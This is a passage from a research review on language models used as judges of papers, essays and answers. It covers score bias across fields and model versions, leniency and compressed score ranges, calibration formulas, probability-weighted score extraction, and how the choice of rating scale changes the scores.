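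The mix of papers also affects a model's overall bias. Li and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 sample across four decisions, only one of which was rejection. In Fichtl and colleagues' random sample, 58% of the papers were rejects. If a model is more generous to weak papers, a sample with few of them will make it look stricter. GPT-5.4's bias of −0.54 might therefore be closer to zero, or even positive, across all ICLR submissions.

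### Differences between fields

Qin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to match the human mean and standard deviation, using one correction for all fields. The corrected scores therefore have no mean bias over the whole sample.

The bias remained within individual fields. All four models' corrected scores for learning theory papers were 0.36 to 0.62 points below the human reference. Their scores were above the reference for societal questions and AI ethics, and within 0.11 points of it for generative models and reinforcement learning. A conference that applied this correction to every submission would put theory papers at a disadvantage compared with human review.

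The models' rankings also agreed less with human rankings for ethics papers than for theory papers. Noisier human ratings may explain part of this difference, since the reliability of the human average was 0.60 in ethics and about 0.72 in generative models and reinforcement learning. But random noise in the reviews would not shift a whole field's average in one direction.

Other studies disagree about which fields models favour. On ICLR 2023 papers, Li and colleagues found that six lenient models overrated theory and infrastructure by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and fields such as deep learning by 1.2 to 1.75, which fits the result for learning theory. But Zhu and colleagues, using GPT-5-mini on papers from the same conference, found that theory was among the fields where large positive gaps between model and human scores were more common. Any adjustment for field would therefore have to be estimated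 with the same model and prompt that produce the scores.

The gap also varies widely between papers in the same field. Li and colleagues found gaps from about −2 to +4 on individual papers for most of the 12 models, even in fields where the average gap was small.

Qin and colleagues looked for features of papers that go with a larger gap between model and human scores. They adjusted for author characteristics, review conditions, research area and SciBERT's prediction of the human rating, but not for the papers' other features. Title length had the largest association. The gap was 0.74 to 0.91 points larger for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest. It was 0.10 to 0.29 points smaller for papers dense in formulas. Both results held for all four models. The title result doesn't show that lengthening a title would raise a paper's score, because long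 titles may be more common on particular kinds of papers. The gap could also reflect human preferences as much as the models'.

### Changes from one model version to the next

A correction can also become outdated when a company replaces its model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tests twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5.5, on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Even when the prompt stated a 30% acceptance rate, two versions of Claude Opus differed by 79 percentage points in the share of papers they accepted, so one must have accepted at least 79% and the other at most 21%.

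The later versions of Opus and Gemini wrote more damaging critiques. To measure the effect, the researchers removed the scores from the written reviews and swapped the critiques between versions. The later critiques alone lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The drop for Opus was also 35 points when a model from outside the comparison did the scoring. When a rewrite kept every technical point but removed the evaluative wording, the drop was still 24 points, so most of the added severity came from the content of the criticism rather than its tone.

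The same study suggests that models may score older papers higher if their training data shows that the papers succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the first authors of 27 ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone and gave no wrong names. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it reported recognising, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected, though this is a small sample. The ICLR 2027 papers were still under review, so their decisions could not have been in the models' training data.

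Newer models are not always stricter. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports nearly identical average overall scores from GPT-4o (81.92) and GPT-5 (81.93) on the same 276 finance papers, although GPT-5 scored originality 0.29 points lower and significance 0.22 points lower.

Some recent models also give scores close to those of human reviewers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measures the distance between each model's score and the average of all but one of a paper's human reviewers, on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. As a share of the scale's length, the average distance was 0.118 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.189 for GPT-5.5 and 0.209 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the reviewer left out, it was 0.165. These figures don't show the direction of the bias, but they limit its size, because a mean bias can't exceed the mean absolute error. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore scored papers too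 high or too low by at most 12% of the scale. On the Brazilian school essays described earlier, it scored 189 points too low on a 1,000-point scale, or 19%.

### Is the generosity learned from people?

Supervisors are known to rate leniently, and a model trained on human writing might have learned to do the same. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives from 1 to 5. One version of the scale used labels from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The other defined each score as a fifth of the group, so that a 1 meant the worst 20%.

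| Rating | Employees in one firm | GPT-5-mini, labelled scale | GPT-5-mini, scale of fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 50.7% | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 2.2% | 13.5% |

The firm's figures come from one of ten published distributions that Rilke and Sliwka collected. Across the ten, the middle category holds between 17% and 81% of employees, but the lowest two ratings never make up more than 9%. Scores on the labelled scale can't prove that the model was lenient, because most of these executives may have met expectations. The scale of fifths shows that it was lenient, because each score should go to 20% of the group, giving an average of 3, and the model's average was 3.57.

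Leniency decreased when the evidence was clearer. In a second test, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five set levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without knowing the levels. On the labelled scale, that instance gave about four fifths of the worst applications a 2 instead of a 1. When it rated five applications at a time on the scale of fifths, it gave each score to roughly 20% of them. Only 0.8% of executives had received a 1, even when they were rated five at a time.

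Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model's leniency towards executives comes from its training text, because people tend to write favourably about performance and avoid extreme criticism. They did not test this explanation, and their third experiment shows that the model is not lenient in all the ways people are. Workers had typed out the text shown in 100 images, and human supervisors estimated each worker's percentage of correct answers from a sample of ten. Supervisors gave ratings 9.7 points higher when the rating determined the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini received the same information and instructions, but the bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points.

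Peer review provides further evidence that models don't simply imitate human raters. ICLR reviewers are strict, with an average score of 4.3 in the 2026 sample, while supervisors in firms are lenient. A model that copied the usual raters for each task would be strict with papers and lenient with employees, but many models are generous to both. They may still have learned a general preference for favourable language, and the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant could strengthen or weaken it. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 have opposite biases under the same prompt, and two versions of Claude Opus also differ, which suggests that developers' choices matter. Scoring the same papers with one model before and after assistant training would directly test the effect of that training.

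## Do models use less of the scale than people, and is that a fault?

Most models' scores cover a narrower part of the scale than human scores do. A judge with little ability to tell good work from bad should keep its scores close to the average, so a narrow range is not in itself a fault. By that standard, many models' scores are still too widely spread.

### Scores for research papers

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They compared reviews people wrote with a model's help to reviews a model wrote alone. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each published review came from a model, and counted a review as assisted if the share exceeded 15%. For the reviews written by a model alone, they had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences,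 including 540 from ICLR.

GPT-4o's ratings fell almost entirely between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper. On ICLR papers without signs of model-written text, they averaged 1.6 points above the human ratings. The gap was smaller on accepted papers, at 0.7 points, because people also give those papers ratings close to 6 or 7.

The assisted reviews distinguished papers much better. Sharma and colleagues used one randomly chosen human review of each paper to gauge its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. Where the chosen review gave a 3 or less, assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones. The difference disappeared for medium and strong papers. Counting a rating above 5 as a vote to accept, assisted reviews matched the conference's decision nearly as often as unassisted ones, in 74% of cases against 78%.

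Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have lowered the model's rating, asked it for harsher criticism, or used it only to write up an opinion they already held. They can't test these explanations because the published reviews don't show how anyone used a model. They also used GPT-4o, an old model, instead of GPT-5 because GPT-5's training data might have included the real reviews.

Newer models separate papers better, but only coarsely. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compares median ratings for 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, 100 from each decision group:

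| Rater | Rejected | Accepted as poster | Accepted as talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated talks significantly higher than posters. The form allowed only the scores 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and no model used 0 or 10.

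The study's design exaggerates the contrast with people. The human scores are averages, which can fall between the permitted scores, as 5.33 does, while each model gave one rating per paper. The human reviews also helped decide which papers became talks.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found almost no separation between weak and strong papers in the scores of two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large. The audit's 165 ICLR 2026 submissions came mostly from three equal groups: clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts. Human reviewers gave these groups average scores of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. When the models read only the text, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Adding the papers' figures raised Qwen's averages to between 7.5 and 8.1.

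Alharbi grouped papers by their average human score, which exaggerates the human range, but this explains little of the difference between humans and models. The groups' human averages were 3.4 points apart, while the models' averages were 0.2 points apart. If the average of a paper's reviews has a reliability of about 0.7, the groups still differ by about 2.4 points in underlying quality.

Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicts the results. The same models' reviews identified 12% of these errors, and 22% after Alharbi added an instruction to check claims against the evidence. A model that misses such errors has little basis for separating good papers from bad, however much of the scale it uses.

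### Scores for essays

Compression is just as common in essay scoring. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, on a scale from 1 to 6. All 18 compressed the scale, and the median model's spread ratio was 0.62. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human raters' scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

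Compression was unrelated to whether a model was lenient or severe overall. Twelve models scored lower than people on average and six did not. Kimi-K2.6 had a mean bias of −0.01, yet its scores were compressed like the others'.

Some of the spread in human scores may come from essay length, which models may be right to discount. The rank correlation between score and essay length was 0.73 for humans and 0.42 for the median model. The median model therefore scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than humans did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Rangel and Davalos point out that models may follow the rubric more closely by giving length less weight.

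Noise in the human scores also distorts comparisons that group essays by human score, such as the 4.00 for essays that people scored 6. Sunkavalli found that on the Brazilian essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Those essays had no second human rating to check the figures against, but two trained raters had scored each essay in four English collections. To test how much the noise matters, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's score and compared the models' scores with the second rater's. All 11 models still compressed the scale on two collections. They did not compress it on the third, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical model exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays.

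Human raters' scores can cluster too. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) studied 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Experts and three models scored each review on nine criteria, using a ten-point scale, and both groups' scores lay mostly near their own averages. Each model was within one point of the expert it matched best on 59% to 88% of scores, but that level of agreement is easy to reach when both raters keep their scores near the middle.

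In nearly every comparison, the models agreed more closely with one another than with the experts, so agreement among models can't replace a comparison with people.

### Spread and agreement across 42 judges

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured spread and agreement together for 42 judges. Fifteen were models as released, and 27 were modified versions of three open models, with extra training or human-rated examples in the prompt. The judges rated two collections of answers in Indian languages:

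- Community health: 405 answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, which judges rated for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.
- Daily life: 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday matters in eight languages. Three people rated every answer, as did five of the models.

The geometry in the title is a way to picture correlation. Each rater's scores, minus that rater's average, form an arrow with one dimension for each answer. The arrow's length is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. The cosine of the angle between two raters' arrows is their Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 1 gives an angle of 0° and a correlation of 0 gives 90°. Compressing or stretching a model's scores changes the length of its arrow but not the direction.

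The table shows the averages for the models as released. Every correlation is between two individual raters.

| Criterion | Spread ratio | Models with people | Models with one another | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (daily life) | 0.687 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 0.474 |
| Hallucinations (daily life) | 0.784 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 0.364 |
| Linguistic acceptability (daily life) | 0.734 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 0.357 |
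| Community health, mean of four criteria | 0.44 | 0.093 | 0.180 | Not available |

On linguistic acceptability, models agree with one another as much as people do, but a model and a person agree only 58% as well as two people do. For hallucinations (invented content), the figure is 66%. The models must therefore share some basis for their scores that people don't share. For task quality, which is whether an answer meets requirements that anyone can check, the figure is 88%.

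If the reference had been the average of three people, the models' task-quality figure would have been 0.519, above the 0.474 between individuals. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this mismatch by comparing both the models and a held-out person with the same average of two people. On task quality, the models' average angle to that reference was 60.7°, compared with 56.4° for the held-out person. On the other two criteria, the models were 9° to 11° further from the reference than the person was.

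Averaging several judges helped, but it did not always bring them as close to the human reference as the held-out person was. On task quality, the average of just two models was closer than the person. On linguistic acceptability, extrapolating from groups of up to five models puts the average of an unlimited number at 66.5° from the reference, compared with 64.4° for the person. On hallucinations, the remaining difference is under one degree, too small to support a firm conclusion.

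The figures for hallucination and community health are less informative than others. The hallucination rating is a yes or no, so its spread depends only on how often a rater reports a hallucination. The community health data merge 15 annotators' ratings into one per answer, so there is no human–human baseline. The correlations in those data are also so low that only 6 of 40 judges were clearly better than chance after correction for multiple tests.

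### Training that widened scores

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training on human ratings would fix the judges. They trained three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) on ratings of other community health questions. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Version | Spread ratio | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.32 | 0.081 |
| Human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.122 |
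| Fine-tuned on human ratings | 1.07 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on preferences | 1.08 | 0.132 |

Fine-tuning more than tripled the spread of scores but raised the correlation with human scores by only 0.05. The angle to the human scores stayed near 87°. When Mukherjee and colleagues divided the change in each model's scores into components, at most 3.5% of it pointed towards the human scores. For Sarvam-M and Gemma, between 17% and 30% of the change amplified the original ranking. Most of the rest moved scores in directions unrelated to the human scores or the original ranking.

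In a separate test, mapping each judge's scores onto the human distribution without changing their order moved the angles by at most 0.31°. The largest gain came from showing human-rated examples to a fine-tuned Sarvam-M as it scored, which brought the correlation to 0.184 with a spread ratio of 0.63. The researchers did not try this on the other two models.

### How much spread a calibrated judge should have

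Matching the human spread would be the right goal only if a model could predict human scores perfectly. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of the model's scores, σ_H that of the human scores and r their Pearson correlation. The line that best predicts human scores from model scores has the slope

b = r × σ_H / σ_A

This slope is the average difference in human score between two items that the model scores one point apart. For calibrated scores that difference is one point, so b must equal 1. Setting b to 1 and rearranging gives

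σ_A / σ_H = r

A calibrated judge's spread ratio therefore equals its correlation with the human reference. A judge that correlates at 0.5 should spread its scores half as widely as people do. If the slope is below 1, the model's scores exaggerate the differences between items, and if it is above 1, they understate them. Model B in the first section had a correlation of 1 and a spread ratio of 0.5, so its slope was 2 and its scores were too narrow. Besides a slope of 1, calibration requires zero mean bias and a linear relationship between the model's scores and the human reference.

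The formula gives the following approximate slopes for the models as released. They were calculated for this report from published averages, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't report them.

| Criterion | Correlation (r) | Actual spread ratio | Slope (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.687 | 0.61 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.784 | 0.30 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.734 | 0.28 |
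| Community health | 0.093 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

All four spread ratios are below 1, so the models' scores vary less than a person's. All four slopes are also below 1, so the scores still vary more than the information in them justifies. When the models score two answers one point apart on task quality, a person's ratings differ by about 0.6 points on average. For community health, the difference is about 0.2 points. Calibrated community health scores would need a spread ratio of 0.09, which would put nearly every answer close to the average.

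For the essays Rangel and Davalos studied, the median rank correlation was 0.53 and the median spread ratio was 0.62. Treating the rank correlation as a Pearson correlation gives a slope of about 0.85, so the typical model's scores were slightly too spread out.

The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. For a calibrated judge, the average score of items that people rate h is μ + r²(h − μ), where μ is the human mean and r is the judge's correlation with human scores. The human mean was 2.94, so a calibrated judge with a correlation of 0.53 would give those essays an average of only 2.94 + 0.28 × 3.06 = 3.8. The models' low scores for the best essays are therefore expected from judges that predict human scores this weakly, and spreading their scores more widely wouldn't help them recognise those essays.

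A narrow spread can be sensible when a model's scores correlate weakly with human ratings. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), teachers' overall ratings varied more than those of any of the five models tested. Llama 3 and Mixtral had particularly low variance and the weakest correlations with the teachers, at 0.09 and 0.31. The correlation for OpenAI's o1 was 0.74, so a spread nearly as wide as the teachers' would have been justified only for o1.

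### Why even a perfect judge looks compressed

The spread ratio depends on whether the human reference is one person's scores or an average of several people's. In the NeurIPS 2014 example, a perfect model's scores would have a correlation of 0.68 with one reviewer's scores and 0.85 with the average of three. Because the model's scores would be calibrated, its spread ratios would equal these correlations.

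The slope doesn't have this problem, because averaging over more people lowers σ_H and raises r by the same factor. This holds as long as the people's errors are independent of one another and of the model's scores. A slope calculated from individual ratings then also applies to their average.

The same reasoning applies to the models in the Geometry study. If two people correlate at 0.357 on linguistic acceptability, a perfect judge's spread ratio against one person would be √0.357 = 0.60. The models' ratio was 0.73, so their scores were spread less widely than a person's but more widely than a perfect judge's would be. On task quality, the models' ratio of 0.69 matched the perfect judge's, but their correlation with a person was 0.42, while a perfect judge's would also be 0.69.

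### The cost of matching the human spread

Stretching a model's scores to give them the same mean and standard deviation as human scores, as Qin and colleagues did when comparing fields, removes the compression but can increase the errors on individual items.

If the model and the human reference have the same mean, the average squared difference between them is

σ_A² + σ_H² − 2r × σ_A × σ_H

Three choices of σ_A are worth comparing. Write σ for the human standard deviation.

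- Giving every item the human mean makes σ_A zero, so the error is σ².
- Matching the human spread makes σ_A equal to σ, so the error is 2σ²(1 − r).
- Calibrating the spread makes σ_A equal to rσ, so the error is σ²(1 − r²). No other linear rescaling gives a smaller error.

When r is below 0.5, the second error is larger than the first, so stretched scores are further from the human scores, in squared error, than identical scores for every item would be. The errors in the table are multiples of σ².

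| Correlation (r) | Human mean for every item | Matched spread | Calibrated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.239 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| 0.418 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

At high correlations the choice hardly matters. At the correlations common in peer review and essay scoring, it matters a great deal.

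Sunkavalli's results provide a check on these formulas. On the Brazilian essays, the twelve models' scores had an average correlation of 0.515 with the human scores, which had a standard deviation of about 180 points. With these values, the square roots of the formulas give a typical error of 177 points with matched spread and 154 with calibrated spread. Sunkavalli fitted corrections on 100 essays and tested them on 400 others. Matching the whole distribution left an error of 178 points, a linear correction left 154, and removing only each model's average bias left 160. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of distribution matching to overfitting, but the matched-spread formula gives nearly the same error without assuming any overfitting.

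Fine-tuning the judges in the Geometry study to use the full scale also seems to have increased their error. A rough calculation from the average figures, with any mean bias removed, gives a squared error of about 1.05σ² for the released models and 1.88σ² after fine-tuning. Their correlation with people nevertheless improved slightly.

Wider scores are useful when someone needs to find extreme cases. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between the scores of their best model, starting from the human distribution and then using an optimiser to improve agreement. Among essays that people scored 5 or 6, the share that the model scored correctly rose from 9% to 53%. But the share of all essays with an error of two points or more also rose, from 6.6% to 19.6%. A teacher looking for essays to reread might accept more of these large errors, but a student whose grade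 depended on the score probably wouldn't.

Fixed thresholds are another reason to want wider scores. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a conference accepts papers that score 6 or more. About 25% of papers pass with human scores. A calibrated model whose scores have a 0.5 correlation with the human scores has a standard deviation of 0.75, so only about 9% pass with its scores. Stretching the model's scores restores the 25%, but the conference could accept the same papers by taking the top quarter of the model's ranking, without changing the scores.

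Compression is harmful when it produces ties. If the model in this example had to round its scores to whole numbers, about half of all papers would receive a 5. Rescaling the scores afterward could not separate those papers, even if the model had some information about which were better. A calibrated judge with a modest correlation therefore needs a finer scale than human reviewers do.

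## What shapes the distribution of a model's scores?

A model that may answer with any number from 1 to 99 still favours a few of them, so a finer scale doesn't guarantee finer scores. A program that reads the model's probabilities instead of its written answer can get finer scores even from a five-point scale. The spread of a model's scores therefore depends on the range in the prompt and how the score is extracted, as well as on how well the model can tell good work from bad.

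### From probabilities to a number

The score-token distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible scores when it writes one. Each probability belongs to a token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model writes in one step.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate journal articles on the scale of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The scale runs from 1* to 4*. One of their examples shows how a program gets from the model's reply to a score:

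1. Find the token that contains the score. In the reply "Score: 3*", the digit is the fourth token.
2. Read the log probabilities of the possible scores at that position. They were −0.0032 for 3, −5.75 for 2 and −9.88 for 4.
3. Convert them to probabilities by exponentiating, which gives 0.99678, 0.00317 and 0.00005.
4. Divide each by their sum, so that the probabilities of the scores add up to 1.
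5. Turn the distribution into one number. The probability-weighted mean is 2.997.

The division in step 4 hides how likely the model was to write something other than a score. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, therefore discarded any rating for which the valid digits together had less than 20% of the probability. Scores of more than one digit complicate the calculation. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, asked models for totals from 0 to 24, so the calculation had to allow for the chance that a 1 was the first digit of a 14.

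Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers can instead ask for the same rating several times and count the answers. In Thelwall and Yang's data, the token probabilities roughly matched the scores the model gave over repeated requests.

### How the extraction rule changes the spread

Suppose that a model rates two papers from 1 to 5 and assigns these invented probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
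|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Paper B | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The most likely score, or mode, is 4 for both papers. The weighted mean for Paper A is 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.6, and for Paper B it is 4.4. A program could also have the model rate each paper several times and average the answers. Five ratings of Paper A might be 4, 3, 4, 2 and 4, which average 3.4. With more ratings, the average approaches 3.6 if the program samples at temperature 1, where the model picks each token with the probability it computed.

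Suppose that half of a large collection of papers resemble Paper A and half resemble Paper B. The figures after ± are standard deviations of the random variation in a paper's score.

| Reported score | Papers like A | Papers like B | Standard deviation across the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted mean | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.40 |
| Average of five ratings | 3.6 ± 0.36 | 4.4 ± 0.26 | 0.51 |
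| One sampled rating | 3.6 ± 0.80 | 4.4 ± 0.58 | 0.81 |

If human scores for the same papers had a standard deviation of 0.8, the model's spread ratio would be 0, 0.5, 0.6 or 1.0, depending only on the rule. The single ratings match the human spread, but random sampling adds half of their standard deviation, and that half doesn't help identify the better papers. Published spread ratios are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same rule.

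The rules also cluster scores at different values. Most likely scores and single ratings are whole numbers, averages of five whole-number ratings are multiples of 0.2, and weighted means can fall anywhere on the scale. Using the most likely score can exaggerate a small difference between papers. If a model puts 51% on a 3 and 49% on a 4 for one paper, and the reverse for another, their most likely scores are a point apart, but their means are 3.49 and 3.51.

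### Does the mean work better?

The weighted mean goes back to G-Eval, Liu and colleagues' 2023 method for rating generated text with GPT-4. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) note that Liu and colleagues described the mean's benefits without comparing it with the mode.

Wang, Zhang and Choi made that comparison with four models on two collections of paired answers, RewardBench and MT-Bench, in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. The judge earned one point for giving the better answer the higher score and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered different models, types of question and ways of asking. The table shows the percentage of points earned on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9.

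| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mode, without reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Breaking the ties this way should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

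These results show that the model's probabilities contain information about quality that its written score leaves out. The mean may still be no better calibrated against human scores, because a model can choose the better of two answers even if its scores are higher or lower than human scores overall.

Thelwall and Yang found a smaller advantage for weighted means on 96,800 articles submitted to the REF in 2021. ChatGPT read only titles and abstracts, and rated each article five times. Because the REF had destroyed the scores of individual articles, Thelwall and Yang compared ChatGPT's score for each article with the average score of the department that submitted it. Weighted means gave the highest rank correlation in 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 fields contained 98% of the articles. The exceptions were mostly in the arts and humanities, where weighted means gave the highest correlation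 in only 3 of 10 fields.

### Reasoning before the score

Many prompts require the judge to explain its assessment before giving a score. Explaining first made the score-token distribution much narrower in Wang and colleagues' tests. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution for one answer fell from 0.82 to 0.31 points on a 1-to-9 scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

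For example, suppose a model is equally likely to write an explanation that focuses on a paper's flaw and one that doesn't mention it. After the first kind of explanation it almost always gives a 3, and after the second it almost always gives a 5. In either case, the distribution at the score token puts nearly all the probability on one score, and the model's uncertainty shows up as variation between runs instead. A program would have to collect several explanations and average their scores to recover the 4 that represents the model's overall view.

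This narrowing affects the distribution of scores for a single paper and doesn't by itself reduce the spread of scores across papers. It brings the mean close to the mode, so more scores fall on or near whole numbers and the advantage of the mean shrinks. In the table above, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of the mode by 1.4. Most of that gain came from the three small models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's mean was slightly more accurate with reasoning (83.6%) than without it (83.2%).

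Reasoning can still improve the judgement itself. Thelwall and Yang found that ChatGPT's written scores ranked articles better when it could discuss each article first than when it had to answer immediately. The weighted mean of the immediate answers ranked them better still, but they didn't calculate weighted means for scores given after a discussion. Both studies used models released in 2024, and Wang and colleagues asked only for a brief explanation, so the results may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

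### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, covering tasks such as judging toxicity, sentence similarity and the quality of summaries. Every rater scored every item on every scale. This crossed design keeps differences between raters or items from being mistaken for effects of the scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so each scale allowed equally fine distinctions.

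The first three rows of the table are intraclass correlations of the absolute-agreement type.

| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the human panel | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the model panel | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Agreement between the two panels' averages | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |

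Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement between models and people. Its intraclass correlation is only 0.013 higher than that of the 0–100 scale, though, and each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with 150 items. The evidence that 0–5 is better than 0–10 is somewhat stronger, but agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench's open-ended answers and on 0–100 for sentence similarity.

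The pooled figures also make the models look better at rating quality than they were, because items from six tasks vary a lot in their scores, which raises any intraclass correlation. On summaries alone, agreement between the two panels on the 0–5 scale was 0.58, and reliability was 0.57 for the model panel and 0.93 for the human panel.

Changing the scale also changed how a model rated the same item, even after the scores were converted to a common range. Agreement between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 for open-ended answers. Some of this disagreement would appear even on a single scale, because the models ran at temperature 1 and their scores vary between runs.

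The labels on the answer options also affect the scores. Lin had 11 open models rate symptoms of depression from interview transcripts, using either digits or letters. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people a model flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points. The models ranked participants better with digits than with letters in either order.

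### Favoured numbers

Scales aren't interchangeable, partly because models give some numbers much more probability than others. On a scale from 1 to 99, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number only 0.002. The 19 multiples of 5 together held about 68% of the probability. Moving from 9 possible scores to 99 therefore didn't reduce ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores, which rose from 17% to 20% of pairs on RewardBench. When they instead used the probability-weighted mean, rounded to the nearest whole number, the same change in scale reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

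Newer models also give certain scores especially often. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to questions from six benchmarks, using 13 ranges, some of them deliberately awkward. When they asked for scores between 6.2 and 7.2 in follow-up tests, the model gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. On the 0–5 scale, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. After conversion to a 0–100 scale, 7.0 becomes 80 and 5 becomes 100, so the same answers seem much worse on the awkward range.

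Familiar ranges produced smaller but still measurable differences. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with both 0–10 and 0–100. The study had no human raters, so it can't show which scale comes closest to human scores. Kim and colleagues measured every range against 0–5, so their results don't support the January study's preference for that scale.

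Telling the model to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer helped most when answers were clearly right or wrong. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the instruction cut the share of scores that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 converted points from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. Larger and more capable judges were generally less sensitive to the range, though not in every model family.

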